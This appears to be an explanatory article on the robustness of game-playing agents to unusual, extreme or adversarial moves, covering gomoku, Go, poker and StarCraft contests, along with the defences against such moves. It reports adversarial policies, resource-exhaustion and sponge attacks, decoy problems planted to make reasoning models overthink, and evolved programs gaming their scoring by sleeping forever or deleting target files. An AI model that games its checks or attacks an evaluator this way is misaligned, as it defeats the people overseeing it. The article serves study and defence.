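# Robustness of game-playing agents to unusual and extreme moves by opponents

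## What counts as an unusual move, and what is a robust agent?

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. Some agents follow rules written by a programmer, others learn from millions of practice games, and a few are general-purpose language models prompted to play chess. The best specialised programs beat every human at chess and Go, but that record comes from games against the usual opponents. The same agent may still blunder, make an illegal move or crash when an opponent does something that neither its training nor its design prepared it for. An agent is robust to the extent that it avoids these failures. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out that when several agents share a world, robustness means coping with a range of opponents and partners as well as a range of surroundings.

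Five-in-a-row, or gomoku, is simple enough to show most of the problem. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, often 15 by 15, and the first to make an unbroken line of five wins. Gomocup's *Detail Information*, the rulebook of a yearly tournament for gomoku programs, lists several variants, including freestyle, where a line of six also wins, and standard, where only exactly five counts. The organisers start games from prepared, balanced openings because moving first is such an advantage. *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*, by Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens, shows that the first player wins two common variants with perfect play from an empty board.

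### How a program chooses a move

The state of a gomoku game is whether each of the 225 points is empty, black or white, plus whose turn it is. There are 3^225 possible boards, or about 10^107. Turn-taking rules out most of these, but still leaves far more than any computer could store.

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns a state into a move, or into probabilities over moves. *Rapfi* (Jin, Duan and Hang, 2025) describes the program that won Gomocup in 2024. Its neural network takes the board as input and outputs a policy, given as a probability for every point, along with estimated chances of a win, a loss and a draw.

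Strong programs seldom play the policy's first choice without searching, which means looking ahead through possible continuations. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes two traditions of search. Minimax search tries every move at each step, since a harmless-looking move may lead to a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples continuations and deliberately leaves some out, and it worked much better in Go. However, when a policy guides the sampling, the search pays least attention to the moves that the policy rates as pointless.

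Many policies come from self-play, in which an agent trains on games against copies of itself. Jin and colleagues trained Rapfi's network on about 30.8 million positions that another program, Katagomo, had produced in several weeks of self-play. These are a tiny fraction of the 10^107 possible board configurations, so the network has to generalise. Even a single line of up to eleven points, allowing for the board's edge, has 397,488 possible patterns. The designers could not count on every pattern appearing often enough for the network to learn it separately, so they had the patterns share weights.

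Gomoku is also a two-player zero-sum game: whatever one side gains, the other loses. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and write $v(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average score of an agent with policy $\pi$ against an opponent with policy $\sigma$. Then

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_\sigma v(\pi,\sigma) = \min_\sigma \max_\pi v(\pi,\sigma)$$

is the minimax value, the average result that a perfect player can secure whatever the opponent does. For the first player in the variants that Allis and colleagues solved, it is 1.

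### Strong, weak, unfamiliar and illegal

Suppose the agent is playing Black in gomoku and has three stones in a row with both ends open, which is a serious threat. White might block it, which is a strong move. If White then wins by playing better, the only problem is that Black was the weaker player. White might instead overlook the threat and extend a line elsewhere. This move is weak but familiar, because such oversights are common early in any self-play run and the agent has long since learned to punish them.

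White might also put a stone in the far corner, ten points from the fighting. The move is legal but almost certainly bad. Two strong programs would hardly ever play it in that position, so the agent has to evaluate a board unlike those it trained on. This makes it an out-of-distribution move. Out-of-distribution moves can also be good, as when a player finds a brilliant move that no one has tried before.

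Finally, White might try to play on an occupied point or off the board, or send text that is not a move. If a referee program checks moves before passing them on, the sender normally forfeits and the agent never receives the invalid input. An agent connected directly to its opponent must check the input itself.

Whether a move is unusual therefore depends on the agent facing it. A champion program that has practised only against itself may never have encountered a stone in the far corner, which a teacher of beginners sees every week. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives a stark example, an opponent that beats the very strong Go program KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

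A move is not harmful just because it is unfamiliar. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested simulated humanoid robots that had learned to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. They first matched these agents against opponents that moved at random or stayed still, which the agents had not faced in training. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in wrestling and running, but 30% to 50% of the time in the penalty game. The agents therefore coped better in some games than in others, but the damage came mostly from opponents trained to find a weakness.

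To distinguish an exploited weakness from an ordinary defeat, Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. An opponent that was simply stronger would beat both the victim and the third player.

### Bad decisions and breakdowns

An agent can fail by playing a legal but terrible move on time. It can also fail as software, by crashing, exceeding its time or memory limit, or returning an illegal move. Under the protocol that Liskvork documents, the program managing a gomoku match gives each engine a time limit in milliseconds and a memory limit in bytes, and an engine that exceeds either one loses, however good its position is.

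Such forfeits are common enough that tournaments have rules about them. Gomocup disqualifies any entry that fails more than 10% of the time through timeouts, crashes or illegal moves, such as placing a stone outside the board. In the results for Gomocup (2026), a new program called SkyZero came ninth in the top freestyle league on the 15 by 15 board. In renju, a variant with extra restrictions, it showed reasonable strength but was not ranked because it timed out in over 10% of its games, under limits of 300 seconds a move and 1,000 seconds a match. In the results for Gomocup (2023), Renjusolver crashed in every game. The organisers attributed this to bugs or incompatibility and had seen the same crashes since 2019.

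Neither report attributes a breakdown to an opponent's move, but such moves can cause breakdowns too. In 1997, a stone placed far away made rival five-in-a-row programs break down.

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, makes much the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An integrity violation makes a system produce the wrong output, while an availability breakdown keeps people from getting timely and reliable service. The distinction matters because the two need very different repairs, such as more training for a program that misjudges strange positions and better code for one that leaks memory or crashes. Some failures involve both problems. A program that has used most of its time on an odd position may rush its next move and play a legal blunder, and the game record will show only the blunder.

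### What the adversary may do and know

Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker a threat model. In the one that matters most for games, from Gleave and colleagues, the attacker controls only the opponent, so in gomoku all it can do is place stones. The victim is frozen, meaning its policy stays the same however many games it loses. Gleave and colleagues defend freezing the victim by noting that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it.

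Freezing the victim also simplifies the mathematics. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ never changes, its replies can be treated as part of the adversary's environment. In the two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions, as described by $T(s, a_\alpha, a_v)$. Drawing $a_v$ from $\pi_v$ reduces this to a one-player problem, $T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha)$, to which ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) can be applied. Results against a frozen victim do not automatically carry over to one that learns between games, because the learning victim's policy changes.

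Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has everything, including the network's weights. With grey-box access, as Wang and colleagues use the term, the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the engine has at least this level of access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the moves the victim plays. Other sources use these labels differently. NIST, for example, counts query access alone as black-box and reserves grey-box for partial inside knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. A setting that sounds strict can still give the attacker extra information. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker has no access to the victim's internals and acts only through its own moves, but it receives the victim's observations as well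 as its own.

### Tampering with the board, or with the rules

Most earlier attacks on learned agents instead altered the agent's input. In a recent example, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker adds small perturbations to the observations of cooperating agents. The gomoku equivalent would be to show the program a stone that is not there. Gleave and colleagues object that most real adversaries cannot alter an agent's input directly. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image.

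Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about an experiment in which other researchers added two moves to a Go position and got KataGo to play badly. They point out that the altered history implied KataGo had just chosen a poor move itself, and that an attacker who could dictate an opponent's moves could simply make the opponent resign.

An attacker can also change the game itself. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) let an attacker delete some of a poker agent's legal options before the agent chose. In the largest version, where the agent could face 5,531 distinct situations, its average result fell from −0.09 to −3.00 per hand, compared with −0.63 when the deletions were random. Kujur envisions an attacker who controls the platform the agent runs on, since an ordinary opponent could not delete the agent's options.

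In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) changed the rules for all players but kept the strategies fixed. Their first test bed was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Thirty strategies played 100-round matches, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered sets.

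Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed nothing. When the new payoffs always gave both players the same amount, every strategy scored exactly 0.5. When they gave a lone cooperator more than its defecting opponent, the cooperative strategies did best. Across all 20 payoff changes, the scores of 28 of the 30 strategies shifted by a statistically significant amount. Scores for always cooperating or always defecting ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. The score for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous choice, hardly changed, probably because copying gives it nearly the same total as its opponent under almost any payoffs.

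The poker experiments used ten hand-written strategies, five rule changes and 1,000 hands per pairing. Swapping the players' cards before the showdown changed the split of the money by about 0.09 on average, and forcing players to go all-in or fold after the first shared cards changed it by about 0.07. Reshuffling the ranking of hands, reshuffling the ranking of cards, and removing all cards below a ten had smaller effects. The player that bet at random had the highest average robustness, which makes sense because random betting doesn't rely on assumptions that a new rule could break.

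These figures are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a strange move under unchanged rules. The strategies kept behaving as before, so in the prisoner's dilemma the study mostly measures how the same strategies score under new payoffs. The poker baseline, played before any rule changed, includes a more relevant result. A fairly elaborate strategy held between 46% and 56% of the money against most opponents, but 24% against the random bettor.

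### Why the win rate is the wrong measure

A best response to an agent is the strategy that scores highest against that agent in particular. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define exploitability by how far the agent falls short of the minimax value when it meets its best response. For one seat at the board,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_\sigma v(\pi,\sigma),$$

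and for a whole game they average the two seats. A win rate is an average over whichever opponents happened to turn up. Exploitability looks for the single worst one. Take a gomoku program that moves first, always answers the same position in the same way, and has won 999 of its last 1,000 games. If the one loss came from a sequence that anybody can repeat, then its worst-case score is −1, the minimax value is 1, and its exploitability is 2, the largest number possible.

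Poker programs show the same gap in practice. *DeepStack* (2017) compares Act1 and Slumbot, which had come second and third in the previous computer poker championship. In head-to-head play, they were within 20 thousandths of a big blind per game of each other (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), yet Act1 was measured as 1,300 thousandths less exploitable. The measurements are lower bounds on each program's exploitability, so the true difference could be larger or smaller, but the head-to-head result did not indicate one.

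Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 episodes with a standard learning method to play Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing uniformly at random. Its exploitability, summed over the two seats, was 4.78, compared with 4.74 for the random player.

These numbers can be computed exactly in a game as small as Leduc. *NashPG* (2025) lists every situation a player can face and works out the best reply to the agent's strategy. Go has around 10^172 states, too many for this method, so researchers usually train an opponent against the frozen agent and measure how well it does. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If it wins nothing, the agent may be sound or the training may have been too short.

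Exploitability can give the same score to agents of very different strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat the agent. An exploitability calculation can miss some failures entirely. The one in *NashPG* wraps the agent so that it assigns probabilities only to legal actions, which rules out illegal replies that would forfeit a tournament game.

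## How can a single move crash an opponent or run out its clock?

The distant stone that broke rival programs in 1997 came from a student's entry in a class tournament. The tournament was the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin, and the game was five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. Students could use any technique, and most submitted ordinary search programs. Lehman, Clune and colleagues include the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, among 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which develop solutions by copying, varying and selecting them.

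One entry was a neural network evolved with SANE, which researchers had already used to evolve Othello players. The network took the board as input and produced a move as output. An ordinary output unit has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, which is poorly suited to an infinite board. This entry instead used units with an exponential activation function, which could produce a very wide range of coordinates. If a unit computes $e^x$, an input of 3 gives a coordinate of about 20 and an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million, so a modest change in the network's weights could place a stone extremely far away.

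Networks that opened with a distant stone won many games, so the evolutionary algorithm favoured them. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board whenever a stone fell outside it. When they tried to make it large enough to hold the distant stone, they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The stone did not improve the network's position, and an opponent that did not crash would have been a move ahead.

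The story is a recollection, from a collection of first-hand accounts that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions by researchers and published in 2020, 23 years after the tournament. They say the collection was fact-checked, but they do not say how many games, wins or crashes this anecdote involved. They also call the moves "nonexistent", which is odd because every pair of whole numbers names a point on an infinite board. The opponents had a bug if the moves were legal, and the network should have forfeited if they were not.

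### The price of one stone

If a program keeps a full array from (0, 0) to the furthest stone, a stone at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) forces it to hold about $10^{12}$ cells, which take a terabyte at one byte each. The memory needed grows with the square of the distance, so an extra digit in both coordinates multiplies it by about 100. Adding memory to the machine therefore helps little. A machine with 64 megabytes runs out at about 8,000 points on a side, and one with 16 gigabytes, or 256 times as much, runs out at about 131,000.

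A list of the occupied points would grow by one entry, holding two coordinates and a colour, and that fits easily in 20 bytes.

A stone can crash the program only if it is far away along both axes. A stone at (1,000,000, 7) stretches a 15-row board along one axis, to about 15 million cells. At one byte per cell, that takes 15 megabytes, which most computers have free.

Some programs would fail before they ran out of memory. If the code calculates the new array's size with signed 32-bit integers, a million times a million comes to −727,379,968, because the true product doesn't fit. A board 65,536 points on a side comes to zero cells. Lehman and colleagues also describe an overflow error, again from 1997. A researcher named Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and the algorithm almost immediately produced suspiciously perfect solutions. They made the simulator's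 force calculation overflow, so that it sometimes recorded a force of zero and gave a perfect score.

A later contest posed a similar problem for every team. Battlecode (2012) is the specification for a yearly competition in which teams program armies of virtual robots. To stop programs from working out where the map ended, the organisers shifted its coordinates by a random amount, so that the top-left corner might be at (10573, 49972). A robot that allocated a full array from (0, 0) to that corner would need about 528 million cells, and the engine could kill any robot that used more than 8 megabytes. Storing positions relative to the robot's starting point solves this problem, but it isn't enough on an infinite board, where the opponent can always place a stone far from everything else.

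### Running out the clock

A much nearer stone can make a program run out of time without exhausting its memory. Suppose a search program considers every empty point in the smallest rectangle containing all the stones. While the fighting stays in a 15 by 15 area, that is at most 225 candidates. A stone placed 45 points beyond the corner in both directions makes the rectangle 60 by 60. Storing that board takes only 3,600 bytes, but the program now has about 3,600 candidates, 16 times as many. A search four moves deep then has $16^4 = 65{,}536$ times as many sequences to examine, so one that took a tenth of a second would take almost two hours. Good programs skip most of these sequences, but the number left still rises steeply.

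The same thing can happen wherever an opponent controls how much a program has to process. In StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, the opponent controls the size of its own army. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues explain in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that programs must act within fractions of a second and may have to command hundreds of units at once. A bot that checks each of its units against each enemy unit does twice the work when the enemy army doubles.

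AIIDE's *Tournament Rules* (2025), which govern the longest-running yearly StarCraft contest for programs, limit how long a bot can take on each frame. A game can last 86,400 frames, or an hour of play at 24 frames a second, which makes each frame about 42 milliseconds long. A bot loses if one frame takes more than 10 seconds, if 10 frames take more than a second each, or if 320 frames take more than 55 milliseconds each. An opponent whose army slowed the bot's code past 55 milliseconds a frame for 320 frames, about 13 seconds of play, would therefore win on time even if it was losing the battle. It is unclear whether anyone has built a bot to win this way.

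Battlecode limits computation by counting instructions instead of seconds. *Java bytecode hacking for fun and profit* (2014), a guide by one of the 2012 winners, puts the usual limit at 6,000 to 10,000 instructions per robot per turn. Once a robot exceeds the limit, the engine moves on to the next robot, and the first may miss its chance to move or fire. In the guide's example, a simple loop over every enemy in view uses 12 instructions plus 10 for each enemy, not counting the scan itself, and careful rewriting reduces the 10 to 7. Comparing every enemy with every other would take at least 10,000 instructions for 100 enemies, so a large enough group of enemies could use up a robot's whole turn.

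Opponents could also send messages. In the 2012 game, a broadcast went into the incoming queue of every robot in range. Messages had no maximum size, though sending each byte used up flux, the game's resource. Two million integers would take up 8 megabytes, the whole memory allowance of a robot that stored them. Team 047, who won that year, wrote in their strategy report that their scouts recorded enemy messages and that they made "some forays into various message attacks", but they don't give results for the attacks. They found the other teams' formats too hard to decode, so they used the recordings to identify their opponent and switched strategy against one rival.

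Team 047's report measures how many instructions a robot uses when it only has to receive messages. The team's idle loop for waiting robots used 69 instructions a turn, which rose to about 130 under heavy messaging. Those messages may have been the team's own as much as the enemy's, and 130 is still far below the limit, so the increase was modest. But experts had trimmed this loop instruction by instruction, and a careless one would have used more.

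Most recorded breakdowns in these contests look accidental. The organisers of another StarCraft competition warn in *Registration & Submission* that many earlier entries always crashed or timed out on some maps. A bot can also slow itself down over a tournament. AIIDE lets bots save files between rounds to learn about their opponents, but warns against saving a separate file for every game, because reading thousands of them may make a bot time out. In 2017, each bot had to play 2,970 games, according to Čertický and colleagues.

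### Inputs built to be slow

Security researchers call this an algorithmic complexity attack. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that a small amount of carefully chosen data could paralyse a program that handled ordinary data quickly. Their main target was the hash table, which programs use to store and find items. A hash function assigns each item to one of many buckets. If the items spread out evenly, adding $n$ of them takes time proportional to $n$. If they all land in one bucket, the program has to look through everything already there before adding the next item, so the total time grows with $n^2$.

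To attack the programming language Perl, Crosby and Wallach searched for short strings that its hash function turned into zero. They found 46 in half an hour of computing. Any three of these joined together also gave zero, which made $46^3 = 97{,}336$ colliding strings. Loading about 90,000 of them took Perl 6,506 seconds. A file of strings built to attack a different version of Perl took under 2 seconds, so the slowdown came from the choice of strings, not their number.

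The attack had less effect on the Squid web cache, which took 14.57 minutes to load the hostile addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones. The attacker also needs to know the hash function, choose the inputs and deliver enough of them. A gomoku opponent adds one stone per turn, so it could hardly fill a table with 90,000 colliding entries. A Battlecode opponent could come closer by packing colliding entries into a long message.

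The 1997 stone attack required unusually little data. The victims' memory use depended on how large the number in the message was, and adding a few digits can make a number enormous.

Some neural networks are easier to slow down than others. A network that evaluates a gomoku board does roughly the same arithmetic for every position, but a language model takes longer when it produces more tokens, the small pieces that make up its output. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a network use as much time and energy as possible. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), a paper on a newer attack of this kind, cites increases of up to 6,000 times in real translation services. It also reviews attacks that keep a model from ending its answer.

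Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are even more exposed to this kind of attack. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and Naseh (2025) planted decoy problems in material that such models consulted while answering questions. On three sets of questions, the models produced 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens, yet their answers still fitted the original question, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed the attack. If time rises in proportion to tokens, a game agent that normally needs 2 seconds would need 92 with a 46-fold increase. The experiments did not involve games, however. A move on a board leaves much less room for a decoy than a document does, although a game with a chat channel would leave more.

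### Repairs and what they cost

Crosby and Wallach describe two defenses. A program can use methods whose worst case an attacker cannot trigger, or it can detect a problem and respond to it. Adversarial training exposes an agent to attacks to improve its choice of moves, but it provides neither defense.

For the 1997 programs, the first repair is sparse storage, which records only the occupied points. The search must also be limited to points near the stones, or it will still try every empty point in between. A stone can share a line of five only with the 32 points up to four steps away in eight directions. In the earlier example, a program that looked only at such points would go from at most 225 candidates to 257, and its four-move search would take 1.7 times as long instead of 65,536 times. The program would never consider starting a new group away from the existing stones, but this seldom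 matters in gomoku.

Sparse storage is also slower for ordinary play. Reading a cell from a small array takes a few instructions, while a hash table must compute a bucket and search it. Team 047 found that fetching a single element from Java's standard hash set took well over 2,000 instructions, a fifth of their allowance for the turn, and advised other teams to avoid it. A hash table also brings back the collision problem. Crosby and Wallach recommend choosing the hash function at random when the program starts, from a family in which any two items are unlikely to collide. In their tests on short inputs too numerous for the processor's fast memory, such a function handled 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for a very simple insecure one.

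Checking the input takes fewer resources. On a 15 by 15 board, the program can reject any coordinate outside the range before it allocates memory. Even this check slows a tight loop, and Team 047 made some arrays larger than necessary to avoid boundary checks. On an infinite board, a distant stone is a legal move, so the program cannot reject it. If the program ignores the stone, it will have the wrong position, and an opponent could then build five in a row there unopposed. A reasonable compromise is to record the stone and postpone any analysis until others appear nearby.

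Limits on the amount of data work similarly. Crosby and Wallach note that the Apache web server accepts at most 100 fields in a request by default, which keeps a slow routine from receiving enough data to cause a serious delay. A Battlecode robot could discard messages over a certain length, but it might then discard a long message from its own side.

A search program can avoid timeouts by always having a move ready. It first looks one move ahead and saves the best move it finds, then looks two moves ahead and replaces it, and so on until time is nearly up. This repeats some work, but each extra move of depth usually takes several times as long as the last, so the repeated work is a small part of the total. The program has to check the clock often, including inside any routine that a strange position could slow down. In the gomoku example, even looking one move ahead means trying 3,600 points,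 so the program also needs a provisional move before the search begins.

Battlecode's 2012 engine supported this habit. A robot could queue a movement and keep computing, and if it ran out of instructions, the engine still carried out the movement. Attacks took effect immediately, so a robot that put off deciding to fire could still lose its shot.

Keeping a move ready doesn't help if the engine freezes or crashes. A programmer can guard against this with a watchdog, a small separate program that passes messages between the engine and the referee. If the engine hasn't sent a move shortly before the deadline, the watchdog sends a fallback move. It needs its own record of the game to determine which moves are legal, and it must keep a safety margin, which leaves less thinking time for every move. It should also measure elapsed time, not only the processor time the engine uses. Lehman and colleagues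 describe GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software. When researchers limited the processor time of its candidate programs, it produced programs that slept forever and so never reached the limit.

Contest rules may prevent an entry from running a watchdog. Ritsumeikan University's *Fighting Game AI Competition* forbids entries to use threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side, and disqualifies any entry that exceeds a gigabyte of memory, counting the memory used by the game. In Battlecode, a robot could catch many errors in its own code and carry on, though each one used up some of its instructions. It could not catch an out-of-memory error, so the robot would die, as the programs did in 1997.

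Running the engine as an isolated process, with its own memory limit and files, keeps a failure from spreading. GenProg shows the risk of sharing files. In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks. Isolation uses extra memory and adds some delay for passing messages. After a crash, the watchdog can restart the engine, but the engine has to rebuild the position from the list of moves. That list still contains the distant stone, so the engine will crash again without another repair.

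These faults are best found before the tournament. In random-input testing, often called fuzzing, a script plays huge numbers of random moves and reports every crash, illegal reply and timeout. The script is easy to write, but it tests only the moves it can generate. One that picks coordinates between −20 and 20 would never have found the 1997 bug. Good tests therefore include extreme values, such as negative numbers, 65,536 and the largest integer the machine can store. They should also start from full boards and long games, since some slowdowns take time to build up. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs tournaments between Gomoku programs written by language models, and these programs need the same tests.

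Practice games are a poor test against strategies that the practice opponents don't use. Team 047 tested mainly against older versions of their own bot. They had decided that one type of robot, the scorcher, was useless and never programmed it, so they had no good scorcher opponent to test against. They later admitted that this hurt them.

### When the opponent knows the fallback

A fallback move prevents a forfeit, but the opponent can exploit it. Suppose a gomoku program that runs out of time on an infinite board plays the first empty point to the right of its own last stone. The opponent places one stone 45 points away on the diagonal. That stone stays on the board, so every later search is slow and every later move is a fallback. The opponent can now predict every reply. It must use one move to block the program's row, which would otherwise reach five by accident, and can then complete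 its own line undisturbed.

A better fallback would complete a line of five or block a four. The opponent can adapt by building three stones with both ends open, which the fallback doesn't block, and then extending them to four, since one stone cannot block both ends. Choosing randomly among sensible moves makes the replies harder to predict, but it doesn't make them strong. The safest choice is usually the best move from the last completed search, though the opponent can still look for an attack one step deeper than that search.

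Crosby and Wallach found a serious version of this in Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. Their hostile packets cut its speed from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. When Bro fell behind, the operating system discarded packets it had no room to hold. One pattern of packets, sent at less than the speed of a dial-up modem, made Bro lose 71% of its traffic. Discarding packets kept the machine running, but Crosby and Wallach point out that an intruder could use the first attack to hide a second.

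An opponent can also run down a program's clock over several moves. Under the renju limits mentioned earlier, a program has 300 seconds for a move and 1,000 for the match. If an opponent can make it use the full 300 seconds three times, it has 100 seconds left for the rest of the match. It won't forfeit if it manages that time properly, but it will search at a fraction of its usual depth. A program can defend against this by setting itself a lower limit per move, but it will then lose some depth in positions that need a long search.

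### Who deserves the point?

The simplest rule, used in the programming strategy contest Halite, awards the game to whichever program is still running. According to Halite's *developing a bot*, a bot that takes more than 2 seconds on a turn is killed and loses the match.

Other contests punish lateness less severely. A Battlecode robot that ran out of instructions paused and resumed from the same place in the next round, so overloading it might make it lose a turn but did not end the game. CIG (2012), another StarCraft competition, disqualified an excessively slow bot only on the map where it had been slow. A referee can also play a default move, such as passing, for a late player, but this is again a predictable fallback, and one that every competitor can read in the rules.

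The AIIDE thresholds work like a reserve, since a bot can exceed 55 milliseconds 319 times without penalty. Earlier organisers negotiated similar limits. In *timing restrictions*, a discussion on the contest's mailing list (Juan and foofoo, 2011), the first proposal would have disqualified a bot for 50 frames over 42 milliseconds. Less than an hour later, after "more local discussions", the organisers raised the number to 200. The *Revised Rules* then raised the time to 55 milliseconds and specified that the first bot to break a limit loses. An attack that slows both players can therefore win the game if the victim breaks a limit first.

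Bots needed a separate time allowance for start-up. In 2011 an entrant whose bot was reported as crashing, though it never crashed at home, asked whether the organisers were counting the time it spent analysing the terrain at the start. The entrant evidently could not tell from the results whether the bot had crashed or been slow. Churchill (2011), in *Cumulative Tournament Results*, explained that bots had two minutes in total for the first ten frames, with at most one minute for any single frame.

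When two bots share a computer, one can also slow the other without making a move, by using the processor in the background. In microRTS, a small strategy game for research, both bots run on the same machine, so the *General Rules* require each bot to stop all its threads when its 100 milliseconds are over, and disqualify bots that keep using the processor. AIIDE runs its bots on client machines connected by a local network, and permits them to use all the memory and processing power.

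AIIDE forbids crashing StarCraft on purpose, and the penalty is a ban from all future contests. A bot that crashes the game by accident only loses that game. AIST (2018), a third StarCraft tournament, also bans intentional crashes, along with flooding the game's text console. These rules depend mostly on intent, which is hard to establish when a program has learned its moves. Nothing in the 1997 story suggests that the student meant to crash an opponent. The evolutionary algorithm counted wins without any information about how they came about.

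The same could happen in StarCraft without evolution. Several AIIDE bots choose among strategies according to their past results against the same opponent. If one strategy happened to make an opponent time out, the bot would record wins and use it more often, and its programmer might never notice. AIIDE requires entrants to publish their source code, which helps to expose a deliberate attack in handwritten code, but the code of such a bot would show no sign of an attack.

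The channel an attack used seems a better test of fairness than the intent behind it. If a program breaks because of a legal move sent in the normal way, the program is at fault and its opponent should get the point, since a player must at least handle legal moves. If a program breaks because its opponent took over the processor, deleted its files or flooded the console, the opponent has stopped playing the game and should lose. By this test the 1997 wins were fair, provided the moves were legal. But they were almost no evidence of skill at five-in-a-row, so a tournament meant to compare playing strength should report forfeits separately from wins on the board.

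Organisers can remove much of the problem by changing the game's rules. A limit on coordinates would have let every student allocate the board once, before the first move. StarCraft organisers have ruled on the game's known quirks one by one. AIIDE lets bots stack air units but not ground units, and lets workers slip past obstacles by one well-known trick but not by another. Such a list is clear, but it can cover only exploits that someone has already found.

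Even a clear rule about crashes can be applied only if there is a reliable record of the game. *AIIDE 2023* (2023), an independent analysis of that year's results, describes a game between the bots UAlbertaBot and BananaBrain in which BananaBrain's copy of StarCraft seems to have crashed. One results file listed the game as normal, but there was no final score and no replay from BananaBrain's side, so the official results left the game out. UAlbertaBot therefore did not get the win, although the published rules count a crash as a loss.

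## What do game programs assume about the situations they will meet?

Most game programs rely on a few assumptions about the games they will play, and an opponent can make each of them false with a legal move:

- The board has a limited size. The five-in-a-row programs of 1997 relied on this until a stone landed far away.
- The opponent plays sensibly. A search that skips moves it rates as pointless has no reply ready when the opponent plays one.
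- Only listed moves occur. A poker program that has prepared for bets of $100 and $200 has no answer to a bet of $150.
- New positions look like those from training. A Go network can misjudge a group of stones whose shape hardly ever came up in its practice games.

Programmers rarely write such assumptions down, so it is hard to measure how much each one weakens a program's play. No-limit poker is an exception because its programs contained an explicit list of bets, and researchers could test what happened when an opponent made a bet that wasn't on the list.

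### Why list only a few bets?

Most of this research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. When acting, a player can fold, match the opponent's bet, or raise by any number of chips up to the whole stack.

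*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that a player with 20,000 chips has about 20,000 different bets to choose from. Four decisions in a row with 20,000 options each would give up to $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ sequences, even without counting the cards, compared with 256 if each decision had four options. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) put the whole no-limit game at over $10^{160}$ decision points. Limit poker, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about $10^{14}$.

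Researchers therefore solved a smaller game and used its solution, known as a blueprint, to play the real one. They made the game smaller by grouping similar hands and by using an action abstraction, a short list of bets that stands in for all the legal ones. Tartanian, which came second of ten in a 2007 competition, had a typical list. According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024), it considered bets of half the pot, the full pot and all-in, with at most three bets in a round.

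Choosing the list of bets is a circular problem, as Brown and Sandholm point out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*. It is hard to know which bets matter before solving the game, but the game is too big to solve until someone has shortened the list.

### Rounding to the nearest listed bet

The list restricts the program, but the opponent can still bet any amount. Early programs handled this with action translation, replacing an unlisted bet with the closest listed one and looking up the response to the listed bet.

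*Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) showed how badly a poker program could play when it treated an opponent's bet as the closest bet on its own list. The program listed four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. It measured closeness by ratio, so the boundary between two listed bets was the square root of their product.

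Suppose each player has put $5 of a $1,000 stack into the pot. A pot bet is then $10 and an all-in bet is $995, so the boundary between them is just under $100. The boundary between a pot bet and a check, which counts as a bet of $1, is about $3.16. The program therefore responds to every bet from $4 to $99 as if it were a $10 bet. An opponent can bet $99 with a strong hand and $4 with a weak one. If the program calls, the pot is $208 or $18, but the program keeps using the strategy for a pot of $30.

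Schnizlein and colleagues built an attacker that played poker without looking at its cards. It checked or called until the flop and then folded to any bet. If the program did not bet, the attacker made the largest bet that the program would treat as a pot bet, and on the turn it made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. By then the pot was much bigger than the one in the program's calculations, so the program folded too many hands. Even when the program called, the attacker had risked less than its full stack.

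This attacker won $27.01 a hand in a game with a $2 big blind. In the previous year's competition, the winner, which used rounding, beat the runner-up by 22 cents a hand.

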